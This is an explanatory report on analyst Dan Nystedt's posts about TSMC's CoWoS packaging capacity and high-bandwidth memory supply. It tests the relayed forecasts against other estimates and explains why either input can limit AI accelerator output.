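# Dan Nystedt on TSMC's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory as limits on AI chip supply

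## Who is Dan Nystedt, and why do AI chips need CoWoS and HBM?

Dan Nystedt is a financial analyst in Taiwan who posts on X, mainly about semiconductors. He usually writes about TSMC (the world's largest contract chipmaker), the memory makers, and companies such as Nvidia and AMD that design AI chips. Two of his recurring topics are CoWoS and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", is TSMC's method of joining processor chips and memory side by side in one package. HBM is made of memory chips stacked vertically beside the processor. Nearly every leading AI accelerator (a chip package built to train or run AI models) contains HBM and needs CoWoS or a similar method, so a shortage of either can limit the supply of computing power.

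### Nystedt's background and posts

Nystedt is vice president of research at TriOrient Investments, a private firm that has invested in Asian markets since 2010. According to insideHPC's *Taiwan-Based Analyst Dan Nystedt Talks East-West Tech Tensions*, the notes to a podcast interview, Nystedt is a former journalist and speaks fluent Chinese. UncoverAlpha's *TSMC*, an investment newsletter's profile of the company, adds that Nystedt has lived in Taipei for more than two decades. Nystedt's journalism dealt with much the same subjects as the posts do now. IT World Canada lists old articles on AMD's notebook processors, Intel's flash memory and a South Korean police case over memory technology stolen from Hynix.

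In a typical post, Nystedt summarizes a Taiwanese news report or a company's earnings call in a few numbered points with figures and stock tickers. One example is a five-post thread of 10 December 2025, copied by AI Gossip (2025), an account on the investor platform Longport. In the first post, he reports that Nvidia had booked over half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for two years, attributes this to a "media report, citing equipment suppliers" and lists the tickers of ten companies at the end. The next three posts cover capacity plans, TSMC's packaging plants in Arizona and the ranking of TSMC's customers. The last defines four abbreviations. He opens a post of 10 July 2026, copied by AI Gossip (2026), with the word "Rumor" and credits a media report with unnamed supply chain sources.

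This is useful to English readers because much of the detailed reporting on TSMC's suppliers appears first in Chinese, and Nystedt picks out the numbers and explains the jargon. Sometimes he helps more by selecting information than by translating it. The December thread probably drew on DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, and Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* reported much the same claims in English.

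Relaying a report doesn't establish that its figure is right. In the December case, a supplier told a reporter, who published the figure, and Nystedt passed it on to a wider set of readers. None of those steps added evidence, and several accounts of one report still count as one report. Equipment suppliers know a good deal about TSMC's plans because they receive its orders for machines, but an order doesn't guarantee a working production line, and suppliers gain when investors expect expansion. The July post relays rumours that TSMC had not yet divided its orders among equipment makers, and that some of them suspected a delay meant to force prices down. If these equipment makers were also the unnamed sources for the capacity figure, they were talking to the press in the middle of a price negotiation.

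It can also be hard to tell whose judgement a phrase expresses. The July post calls its capacity figure "a conservative estimate", which might be the view of the supplier, the reporter or Nystedt. Copies of the posts on other sites make this harder. In AI Gossip's copy of the December thread, nothing follows the word "Link", so a reader cannot click through to the original article.

Some of the arguments are Nystedt's own. In the interview with UncoverAlpha, from about early 2025, Nystedt argued that chipmakers were gaining pricing power because their main customers had changed from consumers to cloud companies with far more money. To support this, Nystedt calculated that the industry grew 4.8% a year from 1996 to 2016 and 8.1% a year from 2016 to 2024. Nystedt is responsible for that claim in a way that Nystedt is not for a supplier's guess about packaging lines.

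### From wafer to accelerator

To make an accelerator, TSMC first prints many copies of the processor on a silicon wafer, tests them and cuts them apart. Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the HBM and ships it as finished stacks. TSMC then mounts processor chips and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that connects them. Many interposers are still joined in a single wafer at this stage, which is why it is called "chip on wafer". Finally, the packaging line cuts that wafer up, fixes each assembly to a substrate (the base that connects it to a circuit board) and tests the result. When analysts measure CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, they mean these interposer wafers, not the processor wafers.

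AI chips need the interposer because they move so much data between memory and the processor. For each new token (roughly, a word or part of one) that a language model writes, the accelerator reads the model's weights and a growing record of the conversation from memory. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) conclude in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that in most such work the processor spends more time waiting for memory than calculating.

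HBM shortens the wait mostly by having many more data connections than ordinary memory. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025) compares DDR5 with HBM3E, the generation in many accelerators of 2025. An ordinary DDR5 memory chip has 4 data connections, each carrying 4.8 to 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 2.4 to 3.2 gigabytes per second. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 connections, each carrying 8.0 to 9.8 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,024 to 1,254 gigabytes per second. Each HBM3E connection is only about 1.6 times as fast, but there are 256 times as many of them. HBM4 doubles the number of connections to 2,048.

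Each stack needs a thousand or more wires, too many to fit on a circuit board or an ordinary package substrate, so the design needs an interposer. The wires must also be short to save time and energy, so the stacks must sit right against the processor. Patel and colleagues explain that designers can generally use only two of the processor's four edges for memory, because the other two carry the connections that leave the package. With so little room along the edges, designers can fit in more memory only by stacking it higher.

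Ho (2026), in *Behind CoWoS (part 1)*, interviewed Shin-Puu Jeng, a former TSMC packaging executive, about an early CoWoS crisis over thin interposers, in which TSMC and its customer Xilinx faced a yield of zero, meaning none of the output worked. CoWoS remained a niche method for years afterwards. By May 2024, processors for AI and other heavy computing had become the main reason to expand it. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*, described TSMC as barely meeting demand at the time.

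CoWoS-S uses a single sheet of silicon as the interposer. Silicon can carry very fine wiring, but lithography machines print the wiring in fields of about 26 by 33 millimetres, so TSMC has to stitch several fields together to make a large interposer. Large, thin sheets of silicon also warp and crack easily. CoWoS-L uses an organic layer for most of the interposer's area, and TSMC embeds small silicon bridges only where neighbouring chips need the densest wiring. This allows bigger packages. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on CoWoS-L, according to Nomad76's *TSMC Reserves 70% of 2025 CoWoS-L Capacity for NVIDIA*.

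TSMC can convert at least some capacity from one kind to the other. Saleem, in *Morgan Stanley*, reports the bank's view that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity and that Nvidia could have it converted to CoWoS-L. Conversion presumably takes time, so a single total for CoWoS can hide a shortage of the version a particular customer needs.

CoWoS capacity in wafers can grow a good deal faster than the number of accelerators, because larger interposers mean fewer packages from each wafer. TSMC is aiming for CoWoS packages with 24 HBM stacks in 2029, compared with eight on a Blackwell package, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

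### Why HBM is hard to make

An HBM stack has 8 or 12 memory chips on top of a base chip that handles control and communication. For example, TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025) found 12 memory chips of 24 gigabits each on a logic base chip in the HBM from AMD's MI350X accelerator. The memory maker does not necessarily produce every part. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Prepares Next-generation HBM4 Manufacturing* (2024) describes plans TSMC set out that year to manufacture base chips for HBM4. TSMC does not make the memory chips themselves, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a report in The Information that it has begun drawing up plans for one kind of advanced memory at Nvidia's request.

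Power and signals travel up the stack through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are tiny vertical holes filled with metal. To make them, the manufacturer etches holes into the memory wafer, fills them, attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down the back until the metal shows. It then adds small solder bumps to both sides. Every chip in the stack needs TSVs except the top one.

All this takes up space on the chip. Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary SK Hynix memory chip. A wafer of HBM therefore holds a little over half as many bits, even before losses in stacking. They also say that the main bottleneck in converting ordinary memory lines to HBM is the machines that make TSVs, which is why the industry now tends to quote HBM capacity in terms of TSV capacity.

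Manufacturers then stack the chips. The vias are about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonding machines must place each chip to within a few micrometres or better. The chips are also getting thinner. Samsung said its 12-layer HBM3E stack was the same height as an 8-layer one, and acknowledged in a statement on TechPowerUp that thinner chips tend to warp. To bond the layers, Samsung and Micron lay a film between chips and press each layer into place with heat. SK Hynix forms the joints in one batch heating, then fills the gaps in a single moulding step. Patel and colleagues consider this method far more productive.

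The more layers a memory stack has, the more likely it is to be defective. If each bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks come out good. Patel and colleagues, who use this example, print 87% for the 12-layer stack, but 0.99 to the twelfth power is about 89%. If the success rate per step slips to 97%, the yields fall to 78% and 69%. Real yields are probably lower, because small misalignments that are harmless in a few layers can add up and ruin a taller stack.

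Patel and colleagues think memory makers lose more in producing the wafers than in stacking, partly because it is difficult to deliver enough power to the upper layers. To deal with this, SK Hynix increased the number of TSVs almost sixfold in HBM3E.

### What makes an input the binding constraint

An accelerator needs all its parts at once, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets total output, so that more of any other input would not raise it. For a given period, the number of accelerators is the smallest of three quantities:

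- processor chips ÷ chips per package
- CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × yield
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package

Suppose a company has 40,000 processor chips, 1,000 CoWoS wafers and 144,000 HBM stacks in a month (these numbers are invented for illustration). Each package uses 2 processor chips and 8 HBM stacks, each wafer holds 16 packages, and 95% of packages work. The first row of the table shows the result. In the second row, the company gets 300 more CoWoS wafers. In the third, it keeps those wafers but switches to a bigger package that uses 12 stacks, and only 10 of these packages fit on a wafer.

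| Invented case | Processor chips allow | CoWoS allows | HBM allows | Output | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 15,200 | 18,000 | 15,200 | CoWoS |
| 300 more CoWoS wafers | 20,000 | 19,760 | 18,000 | 18,000 | HBM |
| Bigger design | 20,000 | 12,350 | 12,000 | 12,000 | HBM |

The extra wafers could have carried 4,560 more working packages, but output rises by only 2,800 before memory runs short. In the third row output falls by a third although no supplier has delivered less. (The buyer may still be better off, if each of the bigger accelerators does enough extra work.)

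An input can be in short supply without being the binding limit on production. At the starting point, the company might well complain about HBM too, since it would need more to use all its processor chips, but extra HBM that month would not have produced any more accelerators. A statement from TSMC or a memory maker that demand exceeds supply is therefore weaker evidence of a binding limit than it sounds. The binding input can also differ between companies, because Nvidia and AMD each have their own allocation of wafers, packaging and memory, and it can change from one quarter to the next as suppliers expand. Suppliers try to expand the inputs at matching rates. Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025) reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts used the growth in TSMC's output of 3-nanometre chips to estimate that the company would have to add more than 20% to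 its packaging capacity by late 2026.

The formula is a simplification. It counts yield loss only against packaging, although a package that fails its final test usually wastes good processor chips and good memory too. It also ignores stocks left over from earlier months and anything upstream or downstream of the three inputs. *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that in June 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, named power, equipment and upstream suppliers as bottlenecks alongside chip capacity.

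HBM production can depend heavily on a single equipment supplier. In April 2025 Hanmi, a South Korean company with a near monopoly on the machines that bond HBM layers, withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's plants after SK Hynix placed a large order with a competitor. Patel and colleagues estimated that without the engineers, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its most important products within months, if not weeks. The engineers returned after SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi.

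## What has Nystedt reported about TSMC's packaging capacity, and do the figures hold up?

TSMC does not publish how many CoWoS wafers it can process in a month. At the June 2024 shareholders' meeting, for example, its executives talked about investing to meet AI demand, but TrendForce's account of the meeting, *End of an Era under Mark Liu's Leadership* (2024), gives no CoWoS figure. Public capacity figures are therefore estimates, mostly from equipment suppliers and financial analysts. Nystedt relayed one set in December 2025 and another in July 2026.

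### The December and July posts

According to the thread of 10 December 2025, which AI Gossip copied, TSMC had raised its planned CoWoS capacity to about 127,000 wafers per month (wpm) by the end of 2026. Rivals including ASE, Amkor and UMC had raised their plans from 26,000 to 40,000 wpm. Nvidia had booked over half of TSMC's capacity for two years, not counting any H200 accelerators it might sell to China. Broadcom, which works with Google on its AI chips, came second with 240,000 wafers in 2026. AMD came third, though no figure was given for AMD, and MediaTek, a new customer, would get 20,000 wafers. Two TSMC packaging plants in Arizona would start mass production only in 2028.

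The thread probably drew on Chen and Chen's DigiTimes article, *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, which opens in much the same way. The article credits equipment suppliers and names the same three rivals.

In the post of 10 July 2026, also taken from AI Gossip's copy, Nystedt relays capacity figures of more than 30,000 wafers per month in 2024, 70,000 in 2025, 130,000 in 2026 and at least 200,000 in 2027. "Market hopes" for the end of 2027 were between 240,000 and 260,000. Nvidia still used over half of the capacity, and chips that cloud companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves had become a major source of growth. AMD had sent 50% of its orders to ASE, SPIL and Amkor because it could not get enough CoWoS.

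The 130,000 wpm that Nystedt reports is only 3,000 more than the 127,000 he had relayed seven months earlier. It looks like a large revision because he describes it as "up from 110,000 target", but the 110,000 is presumably an older target.

### What others forecast for 2026

Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 rose by well over half between August 2024 and December 2025. In August 2024, Chen and Shen reported in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* that industry sources expected 70,000 to 80,000 wafers per month in 2026. In June 2025 DigiTimes was still forecasting only 88,000, because it expected growth in Nvidia's shipments of high-end chips to slow. Six months later, suppliers cited by DigiTimes gave a figure of 127,000, which was 44% higher.

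Other forecasters reached about the same figures. Deep News reported that in November 2025 Morgan Stanley, citing its latest industry survey, raised its estimate from 100,000 wpm to at least 120,000 to 130,000. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), a release from the market research firm IDC, put TSMC's target at 125,000. By June 2026 the range was 120,000 to 140,000, according to a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate relayed in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

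The estimates may share sources, so their agreement mainly shows what TSMC had told its suppliers to prepare for. The unnamed supply chain sources in the July post could be the equipment suppliers that DigiTimes relied on, and Morgan Stanley's survey may well have included some of them too. If TSMC asked those companies to prepare for more than it ends up buying, all of these estimates would be too high. The July post therefore adds little support to the December one, and at most suggests that the suppliers had not changed their minds.

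The figure for Nvidia's booking has spread in the same way. Zuhair took the range of 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026 from DigiTimes. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) repeated the range in August 2026, crediting Mydrivers, a Chinese technology site. The reported monthly capacity had risen to between 130,000 and 140,000 wpm by then, so the unchanged Nvidia figure looks much more like the old number repeated than a new estimate.

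The figure of 70,000 wpm for the end of 2025 has better support. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to the research group's dataset on chip components, uses chip sales to estimate how many accelerators Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon made, then uses the size of each package to work out how many CoWoS wafers they needed. By its estimates, the four companies used about 87% of the supply in 2025, or roughly 560,000 wafers (47,000 a month). A straight-line rise from 37,500 wpm at the end of 2024 to 70,000 a year later would average about 54,000. If capacity had been much lower than that, the companies could not have made the chips that Epoch AI thinks they sold or put in stock. The figure for the end of 2026 can't be checked this way yet.

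### Comparison with TSMC's growth rates

Nystedt's figures imply that capacity grows 86% in 2026 and at least 54% in 2027. The 2025 rate depends on the starting figure, given as "30,000+" wafers per month. Growth would be 133% from exactly 30,000, but 100% from 35,000 and 75% from 40,000, the range Epoch AI uses for the end of 2024.

TSMC's executives have given their own growth rates. In May 2024 the company planned to expand CoWoS by over 60% a year until at least 2026, which AnandTech (2024) took to mean more than quadrupling from the 2023 level. In April 2026 Cliff Hou, a senior vice president, put the rate at more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026). In August 2026 Jun He, who runs advanced packaging, said capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years, according to TrendForce's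 *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

Converting these rates into wafers per month (wpm) requires a starting capacity. Epoch AI uses 13,000 to 16,000 wpm for the end of 2023. The nearest figure for 2022 is the 8,000 wpm that DigiTimes reported in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. The table uses these starting points and treats 2026 as the last of the three years of near-doubling.

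| TSMC's statement | Growth over the whole period | Implied capacity | Figure in Nystedt's July post |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024: over 60% a year, 2023 to 2026 | More than 4.1 times | More than 53,000 to 66,000 wpm in 2026 | 130,000 wpm |
| April 2026: over 80% a year, 2022 to 2027 | More than 18.9 times | More than 151,000 wpm in 2027 | At least 200,000 wpm |
| August 2026: nearly doubled each year for three years | Nearly 8 times | Nearly 104,000 to 128,000 wpm in 2026 | 130,000 wpm |

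The August 2026 statement best supports Nystedt's figures because it describes capacity TSMC has already built, which works out to just under 130,000 wpm. The 2024 plan is far lower, but it was a minimum, and by most estimates TSMC passed the planned 66,000 wpm around the end of 2025, a year early.

The 80% rate is an average over five years, including the very rapid growth of 2024, so it does not mean that TSMC will expand by 80% in 2027. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) gives the rate as running "through 2027" without a starting year. A reader could mistakenly apply it to 130,000 wpm and get 234,000 for 2027, not far below the "market hopes" in Nystedt's post.

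If capacity was 8,000 wpm in 2022, reaching 200,000 in 2027 would require growth of 90% a year. Reaching the hoped-for 240,000 to 260,000 would require 97% to 101%, which TSMC would probably have described as doubling every year. This makes 200,000 the more natural reading, but only slightly, because the 2022 figure is so uncertain. If it was 12,000 wpm, even 80% growth a year would give 227,000 in 2027.

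TrendForce's researchers, who work separately from its news desk, also expect close to 200,000 wpm. Their *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) refers to a TSMC plan to expand CoWoS by over 60% by 2027. From 130,000, that would be 208,000 or more.

Past forecasts give some support to the July post's description of 200,000 as conservative. In 2023, DigiTimes's sources expected about 20,000 wpm by the end of 2024, roughly half of what analysts now think TSMC reached. But a late-2024 report on TechPowerUp predicted that TSMC would reach 80,000 wpm in 2025, which was about 10,000 too high.

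The rumoured delay in TSMC's equipment orders could limit its packaging output in 2027. According to the July post, equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive. Machines ordered in August 2026 would therefore arrive between March and May 2027, and TSMC would then have to install them. It could still reach 200,000 wpm by December 2027 on that schedule, but much of the new capacity would add little to that year's output.

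### How much of the capacity has Nvidia booked?

The two descriptions of Nvidia's booking, "over half" of TSMC's capacity and "800,000 to 850,000 wafers", are hard to reconcile. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 to 127,000 at the end of 2026, it averages 98,500 per month, or about 1.18 million wafers over the year. Nvidia's reported booking would be 68% to 72% of that. Epoch AI, which also assumes steady growth between year-end figures, puts Nvidia's share at 53% in 2024 and 59% in 2025.

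The calculation assumes TSMC adds the same capacity every month and keeps every line full. If most of the new machines start up late in the year, total capacity is lower and Nvidia's share is even higher. The other customers' bookings also suggest that the figures are wrong. After Nvidia's 800,000 to 850,000 wafers, Broadcom's 240,000 and MediaTek's 20,000, only 72,000 to 122,000 are left for everyone else. AMD alone needs about 130,000 in 2026, according to an estimate in Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*, and Amazon's chips need CoWoS too.

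One possible explanation is that somebody compared Nvidia's wafers for the whole year with TSMC's capacity at the end of it, or that the Nvidia figure includes packaging by outside firms. The last row of the table assumes that those firms build up from nothing to 40,000 wafers a month during 2026, an average of 20,000.

| Capacity counted for 2026 | Total wafers | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, rising steadily from 70,000 to 127,000 wpm | 1.18 million | 68–72% |
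| TSMC, at 127,000 wpm all year | 1.52 million | 52–56% |
| TSMC rising steadily, plus outside firms | 1.42 million | 56–60% |

Either alternative would bring Nvidia's share back to "over half". Morgan Stanley's analysts included outside firms when they forecast in July 2025 that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers in 2026. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) puts around 510,000 of these at TSMC and about 80,000 at Amkor and ASE, for products including the Vera server processor and automotive chips. If the DigiTimes figure divides in the same proportion, TSMC would handle about 686,000 to 729,000 of Nvidia's wafers, using 58% to 62% of its capacity.

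However, the August version from Mydrivers describes all 800,000 to 850,000 wafers as TSMC capacity. Some wafers may also be counted twice. TrendForce explains that outside firms have mostly done only the last stage of CoWoS for TSMC, attaching finished interposers to substrates. If the 40,000 wafers per month includes that work, some of those wafers are already in TSMC's total.

Nvidia may also have booked more than it will receive. It used about 377,000 wafers in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, so the reported booking would more than double its use in a year. Broadcom's 240,000 would be up from 96,000 in 2025 by JP Morgan's estimate, and AMD's 130,000 up from about 55,000 by Epoch AI's. On the straight-line assumption, TSMC's capacity grows by only a little over 80%, so it could not meet all three increases without cutting other customers' shares. The evidence supports "over half" well for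 Nvidia, but it does not give the same support to a share of around 70% of TSMC's capacity, a figure that needs an explanation of how it was calculated.

### Why AMD uses outside packaging firms

AMD has confirmed that it works with the outside firms, but not that they handle half its orders. In May 2026 AMD announced more than $10 billion of investment in Taiwan (AMD, 2026). It is developing a packaging method with ASE and SPIL that, like CoWoS-L, connects neighbouring chips through small bridges, and it has worked with Powertech to qualify a version made on large panels. AMD names Venice, a server processor, as the product for this packaging, but does not say that ASE, SPIL or Powertech will package its Instinct accelerators.

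The "50% of orders" in the July post could refer to wafers, packages or money, and could cover both server processors and accelerators. If the half going outside TSMC is mostly Venice, AMD may still depend on TSMC for nearly all its accelerators. But Venice and the MI455X accelerator both use CoWoS-L, according to a media report that Nystedt relayed on 24 July 2026, in another post that AI Gossip copied. Each Venice that ASE or SPIL packages would therefore leave more of AMD's CoWoS-L allocation for accelerators.

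In the same post, Nystedt relays a claim that ASE would do some of the chip-on-wafer work because CoWoS-L capacity was still tight. TrendForce attributes the claim to sources in Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper.

TSMC can subcontract part of a job to these firms, or the customer can have TSMC make the processor wafers and send them straight to ASE or SPIL for all the packaging. According to a June 2026 report that TrendForce summarises, AMD was among the customers backing the second approach, and ASE and SPIL were building their own chip-on-wafer lines for it. Those lines would add capacity outside TSMC's control, whereas subcontracting the final stage mainly frees TSMC's staff and floor space.

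The July post attributes AMD's decision to the CoWoS shortage, which is plausible. According to TrendForce's *AMD's Lisa Su Reportedly to Visit TSMC for 2nm Capacity* (2026), AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was reportedly hoping in May 2026 to secure more of TSMC's advanced packaging in person. But customers have other reasons to use outside firms. In September 2025 Nystedt relayed a report, which AI Gossip copied, that some large AI chip companies did so to avoid depending entirely on TSMC. The report added that TSMC was wary of looking like a monopoly.

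ASE and SPIL spent NT$11.2 billion (about $360 million) on plants and equipment in two months of late 2025 to prepare for TSMC's overflow work, according to another report that Nystedt relayed and AI Gossip copied.

AMD will probably need outside packaging firms more in 2027. The estimate in Digital Citizen shows AMD's CoWoS demand rising to 530,000 wafers that year, about 20% of all demand, which implies a total of about 2.65 million. TSMC would process about 1.98 million if its capacity grew steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month. The 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month that outside firms were planning by June 2026 would add 600,000 to 720,000 a year, roughly enough to cover the difference if those firms run complete CoWoS lines at full capacity.

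## What has Nystedt said about HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron?

On 1 October 2024 Nystedt posted an 18-part thread on HBM titled "The Battle for AI Memory Chip Supremacy". His packaging posts mostly relay other people's figures, but this thread is mainly his own analysis. He argued that Samsung had claimed to be first with 12-layer HBM3E but was actually last, about six months behind SK Hynix and at least three months behind Micron. He also called memory bandwidth "a key bottleneck in AI servers". He wrote a thread on Samsung's quarterly results in July 2025 and a post on Micron's Singapore plants in January 2026.

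### Was Samsung really last?

Samsung's claim and Nystedt's ranking refer to different stages of bringing memory to market. Samsung (2024) announced in February 2024 that it had developed the industry's first 12-layer HBM3E, with 36 gigabytes in a stack. A memory maker can announce a design long before customers approve it and buy it in volume. In late September 2024, a few days before the thread, SK Hynix said it had started mass production of its own 12-layer HBM3E, while Samsung was still trying to satisfy Nvidia.

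Samsung needed about another year to pass Nvidia's tests. At the start of September 2025, Micron's HBM3E had passed and Samsung's had not. Korean media reported later that month that Samsung's 12-layer version had passed, some 19 months after the announcement. So Nystedt had the order right, at least for Nvidia, but his six-month estimate of the gap was probably too short. Samsung had less trouble with AMD, and TechInsights found its 12-layer HBM3E in AMD's MI350X.

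Samsung was last with the newest product but still outsold Micron, at least at first. Patsnap's *The HBM Wars* (2025) puts Samsung's 2024 market share far ahead of Micron's. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from the research firm Counterpoint, as quoted in Borecraft's *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin*, and those for 2026 come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

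| Share of the HBM market | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Samsung lost nearly half its share between 2024 and late 2025, mostly to Micron. That fits the thread, since the buyers with the most money were moving to a product Samsung could not yet sell to Nvidia.

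The July 2025 thread covers the worst of this period. Nystedt reported that profit at Samsung's chip division had fallen 94% from a year earlier, and mentioned the US ban on sales of the H20, a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia designed for China. The ban hurt memory makers too, because every H20 contains HBM. But the 94% fall is a poor measure of Samsung's HBM business, because the division also makes ordinary memory and manufactures chips for other companies, and Samsung wrote down the value of unsold stock that quarter.

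### Bandwidth and supply are different limits

The "bottleneck" in the October 2024 thread concerns how fast an accelerator runs. If an accelerator can read 8,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, and a model has to read 80 gigabytes of weights for each token, the accelerator can generate at most 100 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its processor is. If SK Hynix doubled its output of the same HBM, there might be more accelerators, but each would still be limited to 100 tokens per second.

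This kind of limit is real and probably getting worse. According to the newsletter Fireside Alpha, Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni said at the 2026 Hot Chips conference that computing power grows about threefold every two years, while HBM bandwidth only doubles. At those rates, the ratio of computing power to bandwidth grows by about half every two years.

A shortage of HBM limits how many accelerators companies can build, but the October 2024 thread's remark about bandwidth isn't evidence of a shortage. The July 2025 thread doesn't support a limit from either bandwidth or supply. If anything, it counts against a general shortage at that time, because one of the three makers had trouble selling HBM to Nvidia, the largest buyer. In 2025, Nvidia could still run short of HBM that had passed its tests.

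The January 2026 post is about supply, though a company's decision to build is only indirect evidence of a shortage. The post's relevance to HBM also depends on which plant it means. The wafer plant that Micron began building in Singapore that month is for NAND flash, the memory used for storage, and will not add to HBM output. Micron's HBM packaging plant there, begun a year earlier, is due to add to supply in 2027. It will stack memory chips, so it can only help if Micron's other plants supply enough wafers.

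The two limits are connected because designers who want more bandwidth add more stacks to each package, which uses up the supply. Buyers can also accept less bandwidth to get more supply. Nvidia wanted HBM4 that ran at 11.7 gigabits per second on each connection, but SK Hynix struggled to exceed 11. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet ZDNet, reported that Nvidia might accept a 10.6-gigabit version as well to get enough supply. With 2,048 connections, that would cut a stack's bandwidth from about 3.0 to 2.7 terabytes per second. Each accelerator would be a little slower, but all three makers could supply more stacks that met the standard.

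Shorter stacks are another way to do this. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, reports that Nvidia asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of 8-layer HBM4, partly because of heat and packaging yields and partly because memory was scarce. Twenty-four memory chips make two 12-layer stacks or three 8-layer ones. The shorter stack has as many connections, so it can be just as fast, but it holds a third less data. According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, SK Hynix's managers said on their October 2026 earnings call that customers want more stacks from the same total memory so that they can build more accelerators. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*, puts the first volume shipments of the 8-layer stacks in the second quarter of 2027.

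### Who is ahead in HBM4?

Nystedt's 2024 ranking does not hold for HBM4, the next generation. In 2025 Nvidia reportedly raised its requirements for the memory in Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, and all three makers had to redesign their products. Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher* reported a delay of a quarter or more, though Nvidia denied it.

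Samsung finished the redesign first and began mass shipments of HBM4 in February 2026. It claimed these were the first commercial shipments of HBM4, a stronger claim than the "first" of 2024, which referred only to a finished design. In May, Samsung (2026) announced the first samples of HBM4E, the next generation. SK Hynix started mass shipments of 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia only at the end of June, according to Wang (2026) in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*.

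SK Hynix still had more orders. In mid-2026 the blog Borecraft credited it with close to two-thirds of the HBM4 orders for Rubin. However, SK Hynix was late delivering them.

Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix in total HBM sales in the third quarter. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the brokerage Bernstein estimates Samsung's sales at $8.7 billion, up 33% from the previous quarter, and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, up 11%. Bernstein based these figures on South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company makes or packages its HBM.

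Bernstein's growth rates imply second-quarter sales of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix, which is nearly level. But Counterpoint's shares for that quarter, 33% and 50%, put Samsung a third behind. If Counterpoint's shares grew at Bernstein's rates, SK Hynix would still be about 26% ahead in the third quarter. Bernstein and Counterpoint therefore probably disagree about the level of sales, and whether Samsung is now first depends on which of them is right. Both agree that Samsung is catching up quickly.

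Nvidia's share of Samsung's business is harder to judge. *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia was not among Samsung's five largest customers in the first half of 2026. Samsung sells so many phones, screens and ordinary memory chips that Nvidia could be a very large buyer of its HBM and still miss the list. The bank UBS expects Samsung to supply 41% of all HBM in 2027, measured by storage capacity, and SK Hynix 39%, so either company could end up ahead.

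### What "sold out" has meant

Since 2024, the memory makers have been announcing that their HBM is sold out. In the first half of that year, SK Hynix said customers had taken its entire supply for 2025. In 2025, Micron was quicker to announce that it had sold out, while SK Hynix would say only that it had a clear view of supply for 2026. TrendForce relayed concerns in the Korean press that SK Hynix was having trouble settling its contracts.

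A maker is sold out once customers have committed to buy everything it plans to produce. It can say this whether demand exceeds its planned output by 2% or by 100%. Micron was more specific later, in December 2025, when it said it could meet only "half to two-thirds" of demand from key customers, according to NAND Research's *Call Notes* (2025). This means those customers wanted 1.5 to 2 times what they would get.

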